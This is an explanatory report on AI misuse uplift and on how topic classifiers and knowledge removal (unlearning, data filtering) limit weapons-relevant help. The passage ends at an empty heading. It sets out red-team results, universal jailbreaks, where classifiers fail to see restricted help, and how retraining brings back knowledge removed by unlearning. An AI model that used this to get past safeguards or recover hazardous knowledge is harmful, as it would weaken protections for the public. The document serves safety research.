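# Which kinds of misuse uplift topic classifiers and knowledge removal can each address

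## What is misuse uplift, and what are the two safeguards?

Misuse uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful project, compared with using only the internet and other ordinary resources. Researchers worry most about attacks with biological or chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. The models are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests with text and computer code. Developers limit dangerous help from these models in two main ways. They use topic classifiers, which are separate AI systems that run beside the model and block certain subjects, or knowledge removal, which is an attempt to produce a model without the hazardous knowledge. A malicious user could want several different kinds of help, and the two safeguards do not address them all equally well.

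The most important part of the definition is the comparison with ordinary resources. If a model recites a paragraph from a public textbook, the paragraph may look alarming, but the uplift is close to zero because the reader could have opened the textbook. Even expert-quality instructions may not provide material uplift. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a language model and some had only a search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which was which. The model gave expert-quality instructions in all four fields, but it improved the plans enough to meet the study's bar for material uplift only in the radiological field.

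Uplift compares a person's chance of success with ordinary resources, *p₀*, to their chance when they also have the model, *p₁*. It can be measured as a difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or as a ratio, *p₁ / p₀*. If the model raises someone's chance from 1% to 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 3. If it raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the difference is 20 points but the ratio is only 1.5. The ratio shows how much the model changed that person's prospects. The difference, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the expected number of extra successes, so it is more closely related to actual harm.

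Researchers report uplift as either a difference or a ratio. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early study of GPT-4, access to the model raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale compared with the internet alone, and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on biology problems that people solve at a computer. These figures measure performance on tasks that stand in for part of a harmful project, not the probability of completing one, which is why Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests,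 computer-based tasks and laboratory work.

Turning such scores into a level of risk requires a model of the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sketches one. The developer estimates how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Uplift is the risk with the AI assistant available minus the risk without it. In this model, a safeguard can lower risk by using up attackers' time, even if it does not stop every request. The number of people who try can also change. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes, with and without AI, and divides the product with AI by the product without it.

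Choosing a baseline is harder than it seems. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had to direct their comparison group to a plain list of web pages. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how Claude's developer, Anthropic, handles severe risks, makes one of its comparisons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline instead includes whatever AI is freely available today, each new model will seem to add little, however much all the models together have added since 2023. Most studies of novices compare against the internet with no AI assistant, which is the cleanest choice.

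### What kinds of help there are

The simplest kind of misuse uplift is a hazardous fact, a piece of information that fits in a sentence or a document and helps a harmful project. Somebody has usually written it down already, so getting it from a model saves the attacker a search. OpenAI noted in its GPT-4 study that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, calls such access "one small step on what would be a long pathway". The attacker still has to obtain materials, then build, test and release something.

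When something goes wrong along that pathway, the useful help becomes troubleshooting, which means working out why a practical procedure failed and what to change. A bread recipe is a set of facts, but explaining why a particular loaf failed to rise depends on what the baker did and saw. Troubleshooting is closely related to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down in full. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates uplift in knowledge from what it calls real uplift, where an untrained person becomes able to do the work at the bench. While the study was being designed, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio kept directing volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A later text-based model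 seemed to fix the problem, but the episode shows that fluent instructions can fail to match the equipment in front of the user.

Measurements also show the gap between knowing and doing. In contrast to the fourfold gain on computer tasks, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised laboratory trial in which 5.2% of novices with AI finished the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of novices with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. Newer models have overtaken the ones in that trial, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gap now, but the gap it showed is reason enough to count the two kinds of help separately.

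Another kind of uplift is help with designing new hazards. No document explains how to make them, because nobody has made them before. Chan and colleagues describe increasingly difficult stages, from predicting what a protein does, to designing a working one, to producing an organism with dangerous properties, and note that success at one stage does not imply success at a harder one. They found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then confirmed.

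General research ability, the broadest kind, consists of the reasoning, planning, coding and tool use that apply in any field, harmful or not. A model uses the same abilities to clean a data set, plan a series of experiments or program a laboratory robot whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon. Agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools, now do much of this work, and Chan and colleagues note that such tools can make a system more capable than the model alone. A user can get all of this help without mentioning a hazard.

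People differ in which of these they lack. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, while Gupta and colleagues generally required at least one college-level course in the field and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. Novices lack nearly everything, and missing bench skill can hold up their project even when the facts are easy to get. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists already have the knowledge and bench skill, so they gain mainly speed, breadth and a second opinion when something fails. States and other well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms, but Chan and colleagues argue that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute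 terms when combined with expert staff and advanced facilities.

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow this divide. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. The CB-1 user lacks knowledge that other people largely have and that is partly in print, while the CB-2 team lacks rare judgement.

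### The two safeguards

A topic classifier, also called a topic filter, is a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks restricted subjects. Developers train it on written rules and examples of what to allow and what to block. When it flags a request, the service can refuse or pass the request to a less capable model (called fallback). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes this as a system-level safeguard because it operates outside the model and doesn't change its parameters, or weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Much biology and computer security is dual use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so a classifier will block some honest researchers and let through some harmful requests that look innocent on their own.

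Knowledge removal covers any method that leaves a model without certain domain knowledge. Developers can leave documents on a subject out of the training text (data filtering), train a finished model further to suppress what it has learned (unlearning), or steer the knowledge during training into a part of the model that can later be deleted. If removal works, even a clever request can't draw the knowledge out. Classifiers and trained refusals, by contrast, guard against dangerous outputs but "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may infer a dangerous capability from harmless-looking material that stayed in the training text, and Anthropic says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate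 them cleanly.

Which of these safeguards a developer can use depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so a classifier can check every request and answer. The developer can also retrain the classifier after release, keep records, close accounts or exempt people it trusts. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed.

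An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. It runs on the user's own computer, and the user chooses which other programs run beside it. A developer may publish a classifier along with the weights, but nobody has to switch it on. Guerra says of such models that after release "their developers can no longer enforce safety controls". Her team at RAND tested several, found them quite comparable in capability to the leading models, and found that stripping out their trained refusals was cheap and easy. (A trained refusal is the model's own learned habit of declining a request. It is a separate measure from either safeguard here, and it leaves the knowledge in place.)

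Knowledge removal stays in effect when a model's weights are copied, but it may not be permanent. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that unlearning in particular may be reversible with fairly modest effort. The developer also cannot correct a downloaded copy, as it could a hosted model, if the model turns out to retain too much knowledge. Removal is therefore the only one of the two safeguards left for an open-weight model, and any kind of help it cannot prevent remains available to whoever downloads the model. The people releasing these models seem to test for little of this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 and found that one met all four of the testing approaches they propose, while most met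 none.

### A project in three stages

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which kind of help a safeguard addresses. Suppose a person attempting a harmful project must find the right facts, carry out the practical work, and reason through problems that no source covers. Assume that success at one of these three stages doesn't change the chances at the others, so the chance of finishing is the three chances multiplied together.

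| Help from the model | Facts | Skill | Reasoning | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (internet alone) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| All three kinds | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| All but facts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| All but skill | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.036 |
| All but reasoning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.036 |

Full help raises the person's chance from 1% to 7.2%, an uplift of 6.2 percentage points or a ratio of 7.2. A safeguard that withholds every hazardous fact and nothing else lowers the chance to 4%, still four times the baseline. That safeguard would get a perfect score if the developer tested it only with factual questions.

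Withholding the help with skill lowers the final figure slightly more than withholding the help with facts, even though the help with facts adds 0.4 to its stage and the help with skill adds only 0.1. Because the chances are multiplied, the effect of each kind of help depends on the proportion by which it improves its stage. That is 1.8 times for facts, twice for skill and twice for reasoning, which together make 7.2 times. Withholding the help with both facts and skill would leave 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%, which is double the baseline because of the help with general reasoning alone.

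A trained specialist on the same project might have 0.9 for facts and 0.6 for skill, with or without the model, and 0.2 for reasoning, which the model raises to 0.4. These numbers are also invented. The model only doubles the specialist's chance of finishing, from 10.8% to 21.6%, but the gain of 10.8 percentage points is larger than the novice's, and a safeguard on facts or skill would not reduce it.

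Independence is the weakest assumption here, and real projects would violate it in both directions. Someone who has a basic fact wrong may make errors that troubleshooting won't find, in which case withholding facts does more good than the table indicates. But a model that reasons well and can search the web may help its user recover the missing facts, and then the 4% is too low. Gupta and colleagues avoid the multiplication by having specialists rate the likelihood of success at each stage and, separately, for the plan as a whole. Those ratings are also uncertain, because they are judgements about written plans.

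## How does a topic classifier decide what to block?

What a topic classifier can catch depends on where its developer drew the line between allowed and restricted examples. Anthropic's system is a useful example because the company has published a sample of its rules, its training method and its tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers for Claude, one for the user's messages and one for the model's replies. Both are based on a written list of rules called a constitution.

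### Rules and examples

The rules describe categories of content in ordinary English. Sharma and colleagues published a set that deals with chemical weapons. Its restricted list covers obtaining, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled class of agents, and getting around the controls on buying them. The permitted list is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines, cooking, batteries, water treatment, and even "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

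The permitted half also includes some harmful requests, such as help with making a fake ID or writing ransomware. They are there because this classifier covers only chemical weapons, and a request for ransomware is left to Claude's trained refusals or another safeguard. A classifier of this kind should therefore ignore any harm that its rules leave out.

The rules for permitted content also make the classifier better at catching attacks. When Sharma and colleagues added training examples based on these rules, robustness improved by over 40%. They argue that the classifier needs to be trained on innocent text to place the boundary well. Otherwise it flags too many ordinary questions, and the developer has to make it less sensitive. Anthropic later made the boundary more explicit for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. *Activating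 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a middle category in the rules for uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to a weapons project. Those classifiers covered only biological weapons at first.

Next, the team turns the rules into training data. A version of Claude without refusal training writes questions across all the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any answers that are refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team also adds ordinary questions and answers from contractors to represent normal use. Because nearly all of this is automatic, Anthropic can cover a new subject by editing the rules and generating new examples, without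 waiting for real dangerous conversations to occur.

### Scoring a reply word by word

The input classifier is a language model trained further for this one task. Software places the user's whole message inside a template that describes the task, and the classifier predicts the next word, which labels the message harmful or not harmful. It also learns to block attempts to hold the conversation in code.

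Classifying outputs is harder because users see replies as the model writes them. After each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the reply.

To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues take a reply of *T* tokens with a single label *y*, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. They then minimise

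*Loss = λ · N + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)*, summed over *k* = 1, …, *T*

where *pₖ* is the predicted probability of harm after *k* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong prediction:

*BCE(y, p) = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]*

For a harmful reply, a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The penalty applies at every token, so the classifier gets a lower total if it recognises a harmful reply early. *N* is the usual next-token prediction loss that language models train on, weighted by the constant *λ*. *N* is there to keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

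The way the team calculates *pₖ* changes during training. If *sₖ* is the classifier's raw score at token *k*, then

*pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)*

and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start each token counts by itself, and by the end the highest score so far is what matters. The reason is that a stopped reply can't be resumed. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores on a harmless reply are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The user loses the reply at the second token, even though the third score is fine, and the maximum makes the training penalty reflect that. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then gets any correction.

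A classifier that stops a reply partway through may act too late, after the user has seen harmful information. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 replies to attempted jailbreaks. The classifiers blocked 96.7% of them, but in 1.17% of the attempts the block would have come too late.

The threshold is a policy choice as much as a technical one. Sharma and colleagues picked the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms on ordinary conversations below fixed limits. With higher limits, the same classifier would have caught more attacks and raised more false alarms.

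### The person the rules have in mind

Sharma and colleagues designed the system around a novice who wants to carry out a complex scientific process. They argue that a model gives such a person significant uplift only if it helps with the vast majority of their questions and its answers are reliable, detailed and specific. Reliability matters because a novice usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that significant uplift would involve dozens of questions over weeks or months.

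A topic classifier's main target is the universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. A single leaked answer doesn't count as a failure. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a simple model of a project with *N* steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at a step if the user has a fully detailed answer and 50% if the answer has half the detail. Based on the best attacker in their tests, they assume a user of the guarded model gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

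The drop from 95% to 77% offers little protection on a single step. Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% to about 7%, and for a fifty-step process Sharma and colleagues report a reduction of about five orders of magnitude. They warn against taking these figures literally, partly because a real novice can often recover from a mistake by asking again. The model also leaves out what the user could find in a library, so it compares a guarded AI with an unguarded one and does not measure uplift over the internet. Still, the arithmetic shows why Anthropic puts so much weight on long projects.

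Topic classifiers are well suited to blocking explicit hazardous facts and procedures. Someone who needs instructions for every stage of a project has to ask about each one, and a useful answer has to name materials and operations. Such text resembles the classifiers' training data, and there is a lot of it to detect, because each procedure takes many sentences to describe and a project involves many procedures.

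Anthropic's measures leave out a good deal, some of it on purpose. Anthropic says they do not aim to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, though they may do so incidentally. Such facts give almost no uplift. A novice might also get a good plan from the model in an afternoon and then work for months without it. Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely this is, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It also says its protection is weaker against routes to a weapon that it did not concentrate on.

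The three conditions fit a specialist badly. A trained biologist or chemist can spot a wrong answer, fill in a missing detail and ask only about the two or three points where the work is stuck. Partial answers to half the questions might be enough for that person, but the tests would count them as a successful defence. General research ability is a bigger gap, because the rules restrict subjects. A classifier that follows them correctly will let through any help that doesn't touch on a restricted subject.

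### What happened when people attacked it

In the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those from a version of the model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half of that version's average.

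The participants spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours on this, a range Sharma and colleagues calculated from usage logs and the participants' own reports. None of the 113 submissions answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but no submission answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model, and no participant got above six at that level of detail even with all their submissions combined. Over 30 submissions answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so the safeguard would be weaker than the overall result suggests against an attacker who needs only the easier facts.

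The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A system that refuses nearly half of all requests will naturally be hard to get ten answers out of. The result is evidence that classifiers can resist many determined attackers, but at a refusal rate no developer would accept.

The better-known figures come from a later version, which used a smaller model for the classifiers and the chemical weapons rules with their long section on what is permitted. Sharma and colleagues tested it on computer-generated attacks, including methods they had kept out of the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of these held-out attacks, while the same model refused 14% when it relied only on its trained refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter public account of the work, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage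 points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Although that average is small, the mistakes mostly affect chemists. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from a harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues think the problem will shrink. Wider rules also cause more wrongful refusals. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

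Soon afterwards Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week, with eight questions on chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and 339 of them got past the first question. Four answered all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the four needed an average of 50 hours each, and that none needed fewer than 33. A grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have, and a novice would have to find out in the lab. On the other hand, the weapons projects that worry Anthropic take much longer than the week participants had.

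### Judging the reply together with the question

The first system's output classifier receives only the reply, a weakness that more training on the same pattern can't fix. The reply "lower the temperature and repeat the last step" is good advice for a baker, but it might also be what someone making a restricted substance needs. The classifier must give it the same score in both cases, so any threshold will either block both or allow both. The input classifier may catch the second case if the question is openly about the restricted substance. But if the question and the reply each look only slightly odd, each passes its own check because the system doesn't combine the two scores.

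*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the question and then scores the reply as it appears, with the question in view. It can now recognise a reply that is harmful only as an answer to that question. Short replies that depend on context are typical of troubleshooting, so the classifier can also catch troubleshooting help, not just facts and procedures, as long as something in the conversation reveals the restricted project. The list of restricted subjects stays the same, so seeing both sides of the conversation doesn't help if neither points to a subject on it.

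Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by paying people to try to bypass them and get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions at half the detail an unguarded model gives. The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate, but it needed 50% more computing than the older design.

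The team put classifiers in sequence to reduce compute. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Because the first classifier never refuses anyone itself, a high rate of false alarms is acceptable.

In the final system, the low-compute stage is a linear probe. At each token, the probe takes numbers the guarded model already computes as it processes text, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. A standard function then turns the total, *zₖ*, into a probability. Because the probe reuses the guarded model's computation, it needs almost no extra compute.

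The probe also has a different loss, which deals with a flaw in the earlier one. Many harmful replies begin with a harmless introduction, and a harmless reply might begin in the same way. If the label for the whole reply counts equally at every token, training pushes the score for that shared introduction towards 0.5, although there is nothing wrong with it yet. Cunningham and colleagues average the totals over 16 tokens, so that one strange word can't set off the alarm, and then weight the penalties:

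*Loss = Σₖ wₖ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₖ))*, with *wₖ = exp(z̄ₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ / τ)*

Here *z̄ₖ* is the averaged total, *σ* turns it into a probability, and *τ* controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it isn't penalised for giving the introduction a low score. A confident false alarm on a harmless reply gets a lot of weight, as it should, because a single alarm can block the rest of the reply.

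The final system was the cheapest and had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of the four that Cunningham and colleagues compared:

| System | Added computing, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
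| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, where the decision to block depended on a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Paid attackers made an estimated 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours to get past this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

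Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals overstates the improvement. It compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% from the 2025 study, which measured a different set of classifiers on a small sample. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The two intermediate systems refused even less.

The vulnerability counts are also small enough for luck to matter. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The counts favour the new system but don't settle whether it is harder to break, while its cost savings are much more certain. The case for the new system is somewhat stronger than the counts suggest, because its attackers had larger rewards and practice questions with marking guides,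 which should have made their job easier.

Some attackers are stronger than the paid volunteers. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier sequence, using substantial effort and automated tools. A novice is unlikely to manage that alone, but could use a method that a single expert published. Anthropic regards this as the most important threat, so it pays for reports of jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and runs slower classifiers over past conversations to find attacks that got through. It says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of a discovery.

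## Which knowledge can be removed from a model?

Some attackers get past classifiers, so a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge altogether is an attractive alternative. How well removal works depends on what the knowledge is and when the developer tries to remove it.

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Each wrong prediction slightly adjusts the parameters, and a fact ends up in the parameters because knowing it makes some of the text easier to predict. The three kinds of knowledge removal act at different times. Data filtering removes the relevant text before pretraining, so those adjustments never happen. Modular training directs the adjustments into deletable parts of the model as they happen, and unlearning tries to undo their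 effect afterwards.

### Unlearning

Unlearning takes little compute because it doesn't need a new pretraining run, and for some years it was the main approach. The standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), dates from 2024. A developer gives the model text on the restricted subject and trains it until its internal representation of that text (the numbers it computes partway through processing) looks random, while also training it to keep its representations of ordinary text unchanged.

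The researchers who devised RMU also published WMDP, a set of multiple-choice tests. The biology test, WMDP-Bio, consists of harmless questions, but models that can answer them tend to have weapons-relevant knowledge too. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. RMU can bring a model close to that level, but further training raises the score again. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a model scored 26.7% on WMDP-Bio after RMU and 49.8% after researchers retrained it. On the computer security test, its score rose from 28.7% to 54.6%.

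Other retraining tests from 2026 had similar results. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with a different unlearning method rose from 26% to 63% on WMDP-Bio after retraining on 60 examples. Sixty examples are too few to teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge was presumably still there. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods could prevent this kind of recovery, although the inventors of some had claimed that theirs would.

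A low score after unlearning can also mean that unlearning damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case where retraining partly repaired a broken model without bringing back the targeted knowledge. But for RMU on one of the four models tested, retraining raised a near-chance score by about 28 percentage points. Some newer methods do better. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* held the score at 36% after the same 60 examples, but that result comes from its inventors' own test, and earlier claims of this kind have not held up well.

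### Filtering out documents

If a model never learned something, an attacker can't recover that knowledge and has to teach it to the model from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training one 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others of the same size on versions of that text with weapons-relevant biology removed.

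Their filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from thousands of biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained to distinguish the relevant papers from general biology. This classifier runs on training documents, not on users' requests. Because the keyword check takes little computing and handles most of the text, the whole filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The team's strictest version dropped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. It was more likely to catch relevant text but also removed more harmless biology.

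Measuring the result was harder than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on the WMDP-Bio test by ignoring the questions and always picking the longest answer. They had deliberately stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached about 50%, so it scored only slightly higher than a rule that uses no biology. On the full test, a fall from 50% to 46% could therefore mean that a model had lost nearly everything it knew about the subject.

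The team made two better versions. For one, they threw out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other has 1,076 cloze questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Software works out how probable the model finds each answer by itself, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as its choice. These are closed-book results, with nothing for the model to consult:

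| Test | Unfiltered | Keyword list only | Keyword list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| WMDP-Bio, harder multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze questions, but on the multiple-choice questions they kept more than half of the original model's margin over chance. The original model scored 18 points above chance, and the model filtered by keywords alone scored about 10 points above. The remaining margin could come from knowledge the filter missed or from skill at multiple-choice tests, which no biology filter would remove. The cloze result makes test-taking skill more likely, because the same models did no better than chance when they could not compare the options. Filtering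 barely changed general abilities, though the strictest filter lowered the general knowledge score by nearly two points.

Even the improved tests cover only a small part of what a malicious user might want. They measure knowledge of published facts, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also depend on abilities such as reading images and using software tools. The models were also weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The study does show that filtering can keep a body of published facts out of a small model.

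### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. The protection from those other methods also wore off after retraining on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

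O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, since someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more. They think getting the text would be harder. The WMDP tests and data sets cost over $200,000 to make, and those are harmless. Data that taught someone to make a weapon would take more expertise to assemble.

The team also tried adding false information to the training text, using biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. This often raised scores on the biology tests instead of lowering them, possibly because the model still learned something about the subject and the style of the right answers from the fake papers.

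Document filtering looks much less durable in other measurements. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered a fifth of the text out of a training set. A filtered model with about one billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues used about three thousand times as much text.

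Most of this gap probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. A model may learn the vocabulary and phrasing of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about their findings. The subjects and model sizes also differed. An attacker wants answers, so the test with questions is closer to the real threat, but 305 million tokens is not a general estimate of the training needed to undo a filter.

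Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make removed knowledge harder to recover. They kept some of the removed documents, and after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover the knowledge, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression seems to work much better during pretraining than afterwards.

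Researchers also disagree about why filtered models are slow to recover. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information can't fully explain the slow recovery of the *Deep Ignorance* models, because the speed of relearning also depends on how a model's parameters happen to be arranged. If so, even a perfect filter wouldn't guarantee that a model relearns slowly, and developers would have to test it.

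### Anthropic's filtering study

In an Anthropic experiment at about the same time, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They tried six ways of scoring documents and chose a small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, the same type of classifier that Sharma and colleagues built to screen Claude's conversations.

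Filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is reported as a 33% reduction because only points above 25%, the score expected from guessing, are counted. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above it, so by this measure two-thirds of the knowledge that the test could detect remained.

Anthropic's calculation is reasonable, because points below chance don't represent knowledge. But the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% is only 8.7 points above chance and well below what the longest-answer rule scores on the biology questions. The model apparently knew too little about this subject for the test to show much about removing that knowledge. Chen and colleagues also chose a filter setting that caused no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary biology and chemistry, and a stricter setting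 would have changed the trade-off. They did not test whether retraining could bring the knowledge back.

One of the failures that Chen and colleagues report shows how hard it is to check a filter in advance. They compared classifiers on labelled documents that Claude had written, and a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, working from written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the ones Claude had written.

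### Filtering out words

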